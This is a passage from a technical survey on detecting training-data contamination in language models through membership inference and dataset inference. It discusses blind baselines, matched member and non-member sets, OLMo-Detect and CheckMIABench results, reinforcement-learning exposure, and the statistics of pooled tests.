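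Even a sentence with one word changed is a poor control for the original. Nik Khah took 92 sentences from well-known novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 per token. If memorization caused this gap, it should grow with the number of copies of the sentence in the training data. In the two smaller models, the gap was no larger for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. In the largest model it grew, but within the margin of error. The gap probably arises because the novelist's word fits the sentence better. A test that picked the lower-loss sentence in each pair would identify the original more than 90% of the time, mostly because of word choice rather than memorization.

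Differences like these can also hide contamination. In the OLMo-Detect benchmark, Shi, Xiang and colleagues chose members that closely matched the non-members, then replaced them with members chosen at random from the same sources. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the resulting mismatch raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29, lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31, and changed that of a third score by 0.42. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a mismatch by assuming that it always inflates the result.

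### Deduplicating one set against the other

Web text is repetitive, so even a random split leaves much of the non-members' wording in the training data. In the Pile's GitHub code, the average overlap is 76.9%, measured in seven-word sequences. Discarding non-members that overlap heavily with the training data is a natural remedy, but it can create a difference between members and non-members that was not there before.

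However, this filter applies only to the validation texts, which serve as the non-members. Wang and colleagues give the example of a document that occurs twice in a corpus. If both copies land in the training split, deduplication within that split leaves one. If both land in the validation split, both survive, because the filter compares validation texts only with training texts. If one lands in each split, the filter removes the validation copy. The remaining non-members are therefore the texts least like the training data, while the members have not been selected in this way.

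Meeus and colleagues measured the result with their word-count classifier on seven parts of the Pile. On the raw random split, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. MIMIR's milder filter, which removes non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, left most parts near chance but raised GitHub to 0.68. The strict filter, with a limit of 20% on seven-word sequences, produced these figures:

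| Part of the Pile | Blind AUC, raw split | Blind AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.860 |
| DM Math (generated maths problems) | 0.503 | 0.799 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.481 | 0.783 |
| ArXiv | 0.502 | 0.730 |
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.580 |

Membership scores rise along with the blind scores. Duan and colleagues found that the strict filter increased the AUC of the zlib ratio on GitHub from 0.690 to 0.908, and they warn against using the filter to build test sets. An auditor needs unseen reference examples, but choosing them for their lack of overlap with known training data makes them unusual. OLMo-Detect also filters its non-members strictly, but compensates by then selecting members to match them.

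### The blind baseline as a check

Before trusting any membership test, an auditor can check whether the suspect and reference sets can be told apart without the model. The following procedure combines the methods of Das, Meeus, Wang and their colleagues.

1. Prepare both sets exactly as the membership test will use them, with the same trimming, templates and formatting.
2. Hold back a fifth of each set for evaluation. Keep related texts, such as passages by one author, on the same side of this division. When Das and colleagues did so for BookMIA, their AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, so part of the original figure came from recognising authors and characters.
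3. Turn each text into features. Word counts are the usual start, and dates, punctuation, length and short character sequences are cheap to add. Wang and colleagues also use embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.
4. Train a simple classifier on the remaining four-fifths to tell suspect texts from reference texts. Meeus and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the votes of 500 small decision trees. The suspect model plays no part.
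5. Measure the AUC on the held-back texts, since a classifier can always find word combinations that single out the texts it trained on. Report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well, and repeat with other divisions of the data.
6. If the result is clearly above chance, look at which features drive it, repair the sets and run the whole check again.

A failed check shows that the sets differ and often how. When no repair works, some researchers treat the blind AUC as a floor and credit the attack with what it scores above that. On WikiMIA-hard, another successor of WikiMIA, Emelyanov and colleagues got a blind AUC of 0.577, and the best attack had a reported AUC of 0.640. The difference is not evidence of membership, because a better text classifier might also reach 0.640. The model's loss is also a very detailed measure of how ordinary a text is, so an attack can pick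 up text differences that word counts miss.

### Why a near-chance result is not proof

A blind classifier can detect only the differences that its features represent. Suppose an auditor has a suspect set and a reference set of sums, neither of which any model has trained on, and the reference set contains more wrong answers. The same digits and words occur in both, so a classifier that uses word counts can't tell them apart. But a competent model assigns a higher probability to "6 + 8 = 14" than to "6 + 8 = 15", so the suspect set would look like training data.

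LAION-MI's creators translated the non-members' captions into English, then selected texts so that a classifier could not tell members from non-members on average. Emelyanov and colleagues ran a blind check on image features and found 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about what chance would give, but Das and colleagues checked short character sequences in the captions and found 8.9%. Stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces occurred almost only among the members, because the translation program rarely or never produced them. These characters appear in well under 1% of captions, so they hardly affect an average, but they make it possible to identify a few members with high confidence. Repairing the sets until one particular classifier fails, as in step 6, risks the same problem.

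The amount of data also limits the check. With m suspect and n reference texts held back, the standard error of an AUC near chance is approximately:

standard error ≈ √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

Wang and colleagues held back 1,000 texts of each kind, which gives a standard error of 0.013, in line with the errors they report. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.505, so the true value could be 0.52 or 0.53. An auditor with 200 questions in each set would hold back 40 from each, leaving only 160 from each to train the classifier. The standard error would then be 0.065, and any AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 would be consistent with chance. Differences of a few hundredths matter because the membership signal on closely matched texts is often no larger, and a test that pools many examples can produce a very low p-value from a small difference.

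Random assignment avoids these limits because it balances even features that nobody has thought to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers deduplicate the whole corpus before splitting it at random, and do both before training. Das and colleagues add that if a developer filters the training split for quality, the unseen texts must pass the same filter.

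## How strong the signal is when the texts match

When researchers remove the text differences between members and non-members, most single-example scores do little better than chance at telling the two apart on web text that a model saw about once. On maths problems that a developer chose for a later stage of training, the same scores can rank a member above a non-member nearly nine times in ten. These results are compatible because they come from different kinds of data, which the developers used in different ways.

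### Web text seen about once

Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split, and tried five scores on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On a sample of the whole Pile, the largest model's AUCs ranged from 0.51 for neighbour comparison to 0.56 for comparison with a reference model. They also tested seven of the Pile's sources separately, and only GitHub code ever gave an AUC above 0.6.

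The researchers attribute the weak results partly to the size of the corpus and the small number of passes over it. A single text has little influence on a model trained on a huge corpus once. To test this explanation, they compared Pythia checkpoints from different points in training, taking the members from the 100 steps before each checkpoint. The AUC typically rose during the first few thousand steps and then declined as the model was trained on more data. In models that other researchers had trained for varying numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

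Their other explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data. A code file outside the training data may consist largely of licence notices and standard functions that the model has seen many times. This overlap must weaken the signal to some extent, but it does not explain why membership is harder to detect in some sources than in others. GitHub had the most overlap, yet it was the easiest source. Removing the overlapping non-members raised the AUC, but it also made the remaining non-members differ more from the members in their text, so the rise is poor evidence that overlap was the obstacle.

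Duan and colleagues also altered members by replacing 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members flagged only 2.5% of the altered research papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The altered members therefore looked less like training data than texts the model had never seen. Clumsy substitutions probably account for part of this, since they raise the loss whether or not the model saw the original. Either way, an auditor who tests wording slightly different from that in the training data is likely to miss the match.

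Uneven deduplication can make the Pile's own training and test splits differ. CheckMIABench, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, avoids this by splitting Pythia's shuffled training data at step 97,000. Chunks of text from before that step are members, and later chunks are non-members. Wang and colleagues tested the checkpoint from that step because the finished model was also trained on the later chunks.

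They ran six scores on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Score | Lowest AUC across the five models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506 | 0.513 |
| zlib ratio | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Min-K% | 0.489 | 0.502 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489 | 0.499 |
| ReCaLL | 0.487 | 0.498 |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.504 |

None of these AUCs differs significantly from 0.5. With a standard error of about 0.013, the experiment would have detected an AUC of 0.55 but could easily have missed one of 0.52. The chunks also came from the whole Pile, so a source such as GitHub could still be detectable on its own. MoPe, which adds noise to the model's weights and measures the effect on the loss, identified 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate on the smallest model, but only 0.6% on the largest. LiRA's results on other models show that pretrained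 models do contain some signal, but these scores, which take less compute, did not detect it.

Methods that use only generated text do no better. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested several on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method asks the model to pick the original passage out of a set of paraphrases. The AUCs were about 0.5. The researchers only assumed that the older texts were in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than a test on an open model.

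### Source code

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 membership inference competition on code. The organisers gave entrants labelled code files and full access to two StarCoder2 models, then ran the entries on new files and on Mellum, a model the entrants had not seen. Scores based on token probabilities had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61. The winning entry, SERSEM, reached 0.77 on the smaller StarCoder2 model and 0.75 on Mellum. It gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and other signs of a human author, and also uses the model's internal activations.

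The organisers tried to remove text differences by training a bag-of-words classifier to tell members from non-members and keeping only the files it got wrong. But reversing the classifier's answers would label every remaining file correctly, so the words could still separate members from non-members. An entrant who tuned a method on the labelled files could have unintentionally learned this reversed pattern, and the final test files went through the same selection. SERSEM's lead may well come from the activations, but showing this would require training a new blind classifier on the retained files.

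### Three stages of training

OLMo 2's training had three stages: pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" on selected data, and post-training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues built OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, to cover all three. Each of its nine text collections contains about 217,000 tokens of members and as many tokens of non-members.

1. They looked for non-members in the same source as the training data, either in a held-out portion or among texts that Ai2 had not used.
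2. Where Ai2 had kept only texts above a quality threshold, they took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. For one web corpus, the average quality scores were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
3. They discarded any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in OLMo 2's training corpus. In the texts that remained, the average overlap was 5.3%.
4. They then searched the training data for a set of members with the same number of texts, almost the same number of tokens and similar word frequencies. Where the texts had dates, they matched those too. The search, called simulated annealing, swaps texts in and out and sometimes accepts a worse match so that it does not get stuck.

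A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every collection. This is good evidence that members and non-members match in vocabulary, but not that they match in other ways. The overlap filter left no non-members for the arXiv papers or for a collection of mathematical code and proofs, so Shi and colleagues had to drop both from the benchmark.

Across four OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the 15 scores that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best of them, the zlib ratio, averaged 0.68. Training a detector on labelled members and non-members helped very little. The best trained detector also averaged 0.68, and its AUC fell to 0.61 on a collection that was not in its training data. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a detector trained on one kind of text to work on another.

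Larger models were easier to test, but the improvement was small above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the unlabelled scores rose from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters and 0.61 at 32 billion. Some individual scores improved slightly more, with the zlib ratio rising from 0.70 to 0.72 between the two largest models. Part of the plateau may be a ceiling effect, because the zlib ratio already has an AUC of 0.99 on the largest model's GSM8K data.

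The average is 0.68 overall, but it varies widely between kinds of data. The table shows the average AUC of the eight most effective methods and the average number of times each member occurred in the training corpus.

| Data | Stage | Copies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (DCLM-Baseline) | Pretraining | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Maths web pages (OpenWebMath) | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.57 |
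| Python code | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Java code | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| Math Stack Exchange | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Stack Overflow | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Instructions in many languages (Aya) | Post-training | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | Post-training | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training | 1.13 | 0.50 |
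| GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning | Post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| MATH with step-by-step reasoning | Post-training | 1.50 | 0.74 |

The three collections made from maths datasets were much easier to detect than the rest. The high figures aren't limited to one generation of OLMo, since GSM8K was even easier to detect on OLMo 3, where the five best unlabelled scores had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. For ordinary web text, models from two other families gave results within 0.04 of OLMo 2's, so the low figures aren't peculiar to Pythia.

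This largely resolves the conflict with CheckMIABench. Near-chance results on web text that a model saw once do not carry over to benchmark data that a developer put in a small, selected mixture near the end of training. Likewise, an AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K is little help to an auditor who suspects that a crawler picked up a page of test questions by accident. Contamination of that kind may be harder to detect.

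The mismatched version covers seven of the collections. The AUC of every score that Shi and colleagues compared changed significantly on three to six of them, by as much as 0.42. In the matched version, the best average AUC is 0.18 above chance, so a careless choice of texts can affect the AUC more than membership does. Scores based on token probabilities, which include all the most effective ones, were also the most sensitive to the mismatch.

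### Why the maths datasets are easier to detect

Repetition does not explain the pattern here, although more passes raise the AUC in other experiments. GSM8K and the two Stack Exchange collections all average six copies, but the AUC is 0.88 for GSM8K and 0.61 for the Stack Exchange collections. The web pages have nine copies and an AUC of 0.62. Across all 13 rows of the table, the rank correlation between copies and AUC is only about 0.34.

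However, the number of copies may understate how often the model trained on the underlying questions. The step-by-step version of GSM8K has a count of 1.25, but OLMo 2 had probably already trained on many of the same questions in a different format during mid-training. This weakens the 0.90 figure as evidence against repetition. The Stack Exchange comparison is less affected by this problem, so it is better evidence that something besides repetition is involved.

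Appearing late in training is not enough to make a text easy to detect. The most effective methods have an average AUC of 0.58 for pretraining data, 0.75 for mid-training data and 0.65 for post-training data. Without the three maths datasets, these figures become 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters and the stage of training does not. The effect of data type is well supported, but the stage could also be part of the cause, because all three maths datasets come from later stages and there is no comparable pretraining dataset. Further training can weaken the trace of an earlier text, and Duan and colleagues found recently seen members noticeably easier to detect.

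Math Stack Exchange and OpenWebMath are also full of mathematics, but their AUCs are 0.61 and 0.57, so mathematical content doesn't explain GSM8K's result either. They differ from GSM8K in form. Math Stack Exchange consists of forum posts and OpenWebMath of web pages, while GSM8K is a set of short problems with solutions in a uniform style.

A uniform format can't create a gap by itself, because the non-members share it, but it could make a small gap easier to see. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves with the same spread, then:

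AUC = Φ(d / √2), where d = gap between the averages / standard deviation

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that training lowers the average loss by 0.2. If the losses of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.4 and the AUC is 0.61, the figure for Stack Exchange. If the standard deviation is 0.12, d is about 1.7 and the AUC is 0.88, the figure for GSM8K. The same amount of memorisation could produce both results if GSM8K problems vary much less in difficulty than forum posts do. The results could also differ because the model memorises GSM8K more strongly. The AUC alone can't show which explanation is right, because it depends only on the ratio of the gap to the spread.

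ReCaLL's results are another sign that format matters. The score depends on an unseen prefix making members harder to predict, but on GSM8K the prefix had the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues suggest that it acted as a worked example of the format and helped the model predict the members. The AUC was 0.10. An auditor who knew to reverse the verdicts could have separated the groups as well as with an AUC of 0.90, but one who followed the published rule would have mislabelled most of both groups.

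A hidden difference between the two sets of GSM8K questions, such as a difference in difficulty that word counts would not reveal, could also raise the AUC. But on the same questions, the average AUC of the five best unlabelled scores rises from 0.87 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 0.97 on the OLMo 3 model of the same size. A fixed difference in the texts does not easily explain the rise, though a stronger model might be more sensitive to it. Testing a model trained on neither set would settle the question, since its AUC should be about 0.5 if the sets do not differ.

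### Exposure in other words

All these experiments test whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models are also commonly trained on the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) is another version of the paper on semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. It found at least one duplicate for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The search covered only 1% of the base model's training data, so the true figure is probably higher.

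One problem in the coding benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to be unpacked, while a passage in Olmo 3's training data solves the problem with a function that calls itself. A model could learn the task from this passage without getting much better at predicting the tokens of the benchmark's solution, and its loss on the benchmark text might hardly change. Spiesberger and colleagues think memorisation tests are unlikely to detect this kind of learning, so they search the corpus instead.

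Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates, and measured the change in accuracy on both halves.

| Training data | Gain on the half used | Gain on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| Semantic duplicates | 9 points | 7 points | 2 points |

A test that compares suspect questions with unseen ones can detect only a difference between the two groups. When a model was fine-tuned on semantic duplicates, most of the accuracy gain also appeared on questions that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. The pattern varied between benchmarks, and on MuSR even exact copies helped the questions with and without a copy in the data about equally. These results are accuracies, not membership scores, but an auditor could still find no sign of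 exposure in a model whose score had risen by several points because of it.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of ZebraLogic's test items. This version of the paper puts their share of the test set at 70%, rather than at least 49.5%. Even an exact copy may leave little trace when a model is trained on it during reinforcement learning.

### Exposure through reinforcement learning

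In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the text in front of it, which directly lowers the loss on that text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works differently. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. In GRPO, a common version of the method, each answer receives a value that determines how training changes its probability:

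advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Training uses only the final answer from the benchmark's published solution, so it does not directly optimize the loss on that solution or on the question.

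Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training on the same questions. They took 128 problems from MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark, and added half of them to Qwen2-7B's training data. They trained each version of the model on the questions the same number of times.

| Training | AUC of loss | AUC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
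| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning did change the model, raising the loss on the published solutions by 0.56 for members and non-members alike. Accuracy went from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members, so the gap grew from about 1 point to 8. With 64 questions in each group, that gap is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points), and more than half of it comes from the drop in accuracy on non-members.

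The step-by-step version of GSM8K, which comes from OLMo 2's reinforcement learning data, has an AUC of 0.90. If reinforcement learning leaves the loss almost uninformative about membership, this signal probably comes from mid-training, when OLMo 2 learned to predict GSM8K text directly. A high AUC on data from one training stage does not show that exposure at that stage caused it.

Several newer methods look for changes in behaviour instead. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, assume that a model keeps using the line of reasoning that earned it rewards. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model answer a question, then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. It compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the method treats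 the question as a probable member.

In tests with deliberately added questions from four maths and logic benchmarks, Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while perplexity scored 0.51 and 0.53. Two of the benchmarks were AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, half of them members, so the AUC for each has a standard error of about 0.11. The result did not carry over to OLMo 2, where Shi and colleagues tried the method on preference and reinforcement learning data and got an average AUC of 0.47. One possible reason is that OLMo 2 had already been trained on some of the maths in earlier stages. Tao and colleagues found that their method worked better on questions with fewer signs of earlier exposure.

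*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a question and measures how far the model's internal representations move, compared with how far they move when similar questions are changed in the same way. This gave an AUC of 0.80 on one model. But the members were olympiad-level problems from each model's training data and the non-members were 30 problems from AIME 2026, so the AUC may partly reflect the kind of problem rather than whether the model was trained on it.

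Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, avoid that mismatch by taking both members and non-members from the test split of MATH. For each question, they sample several answers from the model and from its checkpoint before reinforcement learning, then measure how much the share of correct answers and the token probabilities changed. A classifier trained on labelled questions combines these measurements. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84 across two model sizes and two training algorithms, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for scores based on the likelihood of an answer.

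These are the strongest results on matched questions, but the conditions were favourable. A full training run made 60 passes over the data, and the method was near chance early in training. The auditor also needs questions whose membership is known and token probabilities from both versions of the model. An outsider is unlikely to have the earlier checkpoint of a closed commercial model.

How well the method works also depends on how well the model could already answer the question. Liu and colleagues divided the questions into those that both versions always answered correctly, those that neither ever did, and the rest. The AUC was 0.49 to 0.55 for questions always answered correctly, 0.53 to 0.69 for those never answered correctly, and 0.77 to 0.94 for the rest. The advantage formula predicts the result for the first group, because when all eight attempts are correct, each reward equals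 the average and the question contributes almost nothing to training. An auditor would probably miss this exposure, but the exposure would also have done little to raise the model's score on that question.

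## Dataset inference: pooling weak scores into one test

A score with an AUC of 0.53 is almost useless for deciding whether a model trained on one question, but a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions. If training made all of them slightly easier for the model to predict, their average score may have shifted by more than chance can explain, and dataset inference tests for that shift. Maini and two co-authors introduced the idea for classifiers in 2021, and Maini and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024.

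### The procedure

Suppose a benchmark's creators wrote 4,000 questions, published a random 2,000 and kept the rest private. The published questions are the suspect set and the private ones are the reference set. To test whether a model was trained on the published questions, an auditor takes these steps.

1. Divide each set at random into two halves, A and B. Here each half contains 1,000 questions.
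2. Compute 52 membership scores for every question. They include perplexity, the zlib ratio, Min-K% with several values of k, comparisons with altered copies of the text and comparisons with four small reference models. Many of the scores are near-duplicates, such as the difference between two losses and the ratio of the same two losses.
3. Put the scores on a common scale and replace extreme values with the average.
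4. Fit a linear model on the A halves, labelling suspect questions 0 and reference questions 1. The model learns a weight for each score and adds up the weighted scores to give each question a single value.
5. Apply the fitted model to the B halves and discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values. If the model under audit trained on the suspect set, suspect questions should have lower values on average than reference questions.
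6. Run a one-sided t-test on the B values. It divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference, and converts the result into a p-value.
7. Repeat everything with ten random divisions into A and B, and combine the ten p-values.

Dataset inference combines the scores with a linear model because no single score works on every kind of text. It runs the t-test on the B halves because a model with 52 adjustable weights can always find some combination that separates the texts it was fitted on. If the 52 scores were independent and contained no information about membership, a t-test on the A halves would typically give a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. This accidental separation disappears on fresh texts.

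The ten divisions reuse the same questions, so the ten p-values depend on one another and the usual formulas for combining independent tests do not apply. Maini and colleagues use this one:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Maini and colleagues call the formula an approximation in the first version of their paper. Whether or not the approximation is justified, the result is never smaller than the largest of the ten p-values, so the combined p-value can fall below 0.1 only if all ten do. The combined test therefore cannot have a higher false positive rate than a single test, but it also has less power. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, which counts as a detection, but ten of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which does not.

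Discarding extreme values slightly raises the false positive rate, because it makes the values look less variable than they are. If the auditor trims each set separately and the values follow a bell curve, a single test at the 0.1 threshold gives a false positive about 13% of the time. The strict combination rule should more than offset this increase.

### Three assumptions

Maini and colleagues state three conditions for using the test. The suspect and reference sets must be IID, the reference set must be strictly private, and the auditor must have access to the model's loss, which the individual scores already require.

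Their example of IID sets is a writer who has several drafts of a chapter, only one of which was published. The published draft is the suspect text and the rejected drafts are the reference. The example is doubtful because authors and editors usually choose and polish the version they publish, so it may differ from the drafts in ways that affect its loss. The drafts may also share whole paragraphs with the published text, so training on the published text would also lower the loss on the drafts and hide the contamination. A benchmark whose creators held back a random portion of the questions comes much closer to meeting the IID condition.

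The reference set should stay private because a model trained on both it and the suspect set may show no difference between them, and the test would then miss the contamination. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, point out that a developer could train on reference data once someone discloses it. An auditor who sends private questions through a company's interface reveals them to the company, so the same questions may be useless for auditing its next model. Zhao and colleagues also describe how someone could make a false accusation by deliberately supplying a reference set that differs from the suspect set.

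### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose training shifts a score by d standard deviations on average, and that the test compares n suspect texts with n reference texts. If the texts are independent, the typical test statistic is:

z = d × √(n / 2)

With a shift of 0.1, a member looks more member-like than a non-member only about 53% of the time. The table shows the p-value when the observed shift is exactly 0.1.

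| Texts per side | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The signal in each text is equally weak in every row. Averaging more texts reduces the noise, so the same small shift is easier to detect.

The formula doesn't depend on whether training caused the difference in scores. Suppose the model trained on neither set, but the suspect questions use slightly more common words, which shifts their average score by 0.1 standard deviations. The p-values would be the same as those in the table. With 100 questions per side, the auditor would probably report no detection, which is correct. With 10,000, the auditor would report overwhelming evidence of contamination even though there was none.

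Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* that if two sets have different average scores for any reason, the p-value shrinks roughly exponentially as the sets grow. In the notation above, its natural logarithm is approximately −d²n/4 for large n. They demonstrate this on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with web text from 2024 as the suspect set and BBC news from 2024 as the reference set. The model is older than both sets, so it could not have trained on either, yet the p-value was very low and its logarithm fell linearly as they added texts.

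A mismatch in the opposite direction can cancel the shift that training causes. More data will not reveal the contamination in that case, although the other scores in the linear model might.

The size of the shift is therefore more informative than the p-value alone. If an auditor reports a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, readers can ask whether the two sets could differ that much even if the model had not been trained on the benchmark. They are less likely to ask this if they see only a p-value of 10⁻¹².

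### The results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts from each. The combined p-value was 0.01 for PubMed Central and below 0.001 for the other 19 parts, so the test detected training on all 20. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. To check for false positives, the researchers split each validation set into two groups of 500 and treated one as the suspect set. The p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, with no false positives.

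The combination rule makes false positives very unlikely in this check, so their absence is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, the rule combines ten p-values of 0.5 into 0.999. The choice of method also depended partly on the results. Maini and colleagues tried six ways of treating extreme values and scaling the scores, and three produced false positives on Books3, a collection of books, or on patent texts. They adopted a version that produced none and reported its results on the same 20 parts.

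A more serious limitation is that the check compares two random groups from one validation set, which match by construction. It therefore cannot show whether the training and validation texts compared in the detections differ for reasons other than training. The Pile's deduplication could have created such a difference, as an earlier section explained. A better control would compare the same training and validation texts using a model that had not trained on any of the Pile.

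Some of the results look too strong to come from membership alone. Maini and colleagues report p-values that were often around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. With 1,000 texts per side, a p-value that small requires a shift of nearly half a standard deviation, or an AUC above 0.6 for the combined score. Duan and colleagues found AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56 for single scores on a sample of the whole Pile. Combining 52 scores should improve on this, but many of them overlap.

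Perplexity had an AUC of 0.63 on Stack Exchange posts but 0.30 on Ubuntu chat logs, where the members looked less like training data than the non-members did. Training on a text should not make it more surprising to the model, so the 0.30 probably reflects a difference between the two sets of texts. The linear model can still use this score, because a negative weight turns an AUC of 0.30 into one of 0.70. This is harmless when the sets match, since an accidental pattern in the A halves will not recur in the B halves. But when they do not match, a stable difference in any of the 52 scores, in either direction, can count as evidence of training.

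Other results suggest that part of the signal is real. Detection improved with model size across four Pythia models, and it worked better on models trained on the original Pile than on a deduplicated version. Stronger memorisation would explain both patterns, though the second is harder to interpret because deduplication also changed which texts were in each split.

A partial replication by Zarzecki and colleagues gave a less uniform result. It used 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile and tested Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The test detected training on three of the parts at every model size, but did not detect training on the fourth, Common Crawl web pages, at any size. Maini and colleagues had detected training on those pages with a p-value below 0.001, though on a larger model.

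### One author's blog posts

Zhao and colleagues tested the IID assumption in a case that seemed to satisfy it. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, all published after the Pile was released, and shuffled them to remove any trend in date or topic. They fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 450 of the posts for one pass. Then they ran dataset inference on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the reference set.

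The model had not been trained on the suspect passages, but every test indicated that it had. The researchers varied how many passages they took from each post, and also trained a small language-model classifier to tell the suspect passages from the reference passages by text alone.

| Passages per post | AUC of the text classifier | p-value of dataset inference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
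| 10 | 0.552 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.532 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.582 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.586 | below 0.001 |

All five tests use the same blog, so their failures are not independent. Still, the first row shows the risk of relying on a blind baseline. With 1,000 texts of each kind held back for evaluation, an AUC of 0.52 is within two standard errors of chance, and most auditors would conclude that the sets matched.

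Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that taking more passages from each post enlarges the gap between the sets. There is also a statistical reason for the p-values to be too small. The researchers shuffled posts, but the t-test counts passages. Passages from one post resemble each other, so each additional passage brings less new information than the test assumes. If k is the number of passages per post and r is the correlation between the scores of two passages from the same post, the variance of the average grows by this factor:

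1 + (k − 1) × r

With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. A thousand passages are worth only about 290 independent ones, and a test at the 0.05 threshold gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

That would not be enough to make p-values below 0.001 likely. The division into A and B may add to the problem. If passages from the same post land in both halves, the linear model can learn from A what distinguishes the suspect posts and then be tested on the same posts in B. Accidental differences between the two samples of posts would then affect the result, which the split is supposed to prevent. An auditor can avoid this by keeping each post in one half and averaging its passages into a single value before the t-test.

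The same problem may affect the Pile results. Zhao and colleagues count only 43 Ubuntu chat logs in the Pile's test split. If the validation split is about as small, 1,000 validation texts must include many passages from the same logs, which could help explain the odd AUCs on the Ubuntu part. Benchmarks often have a similar structure. A reading-comprehension benchmark may ask ten questions about each passage, so 1,000 questions would cover only 100 independent passages.

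Zhao and colleagues take a different route and replace the natural reference set with a synthetic one.

### From sentences to collections

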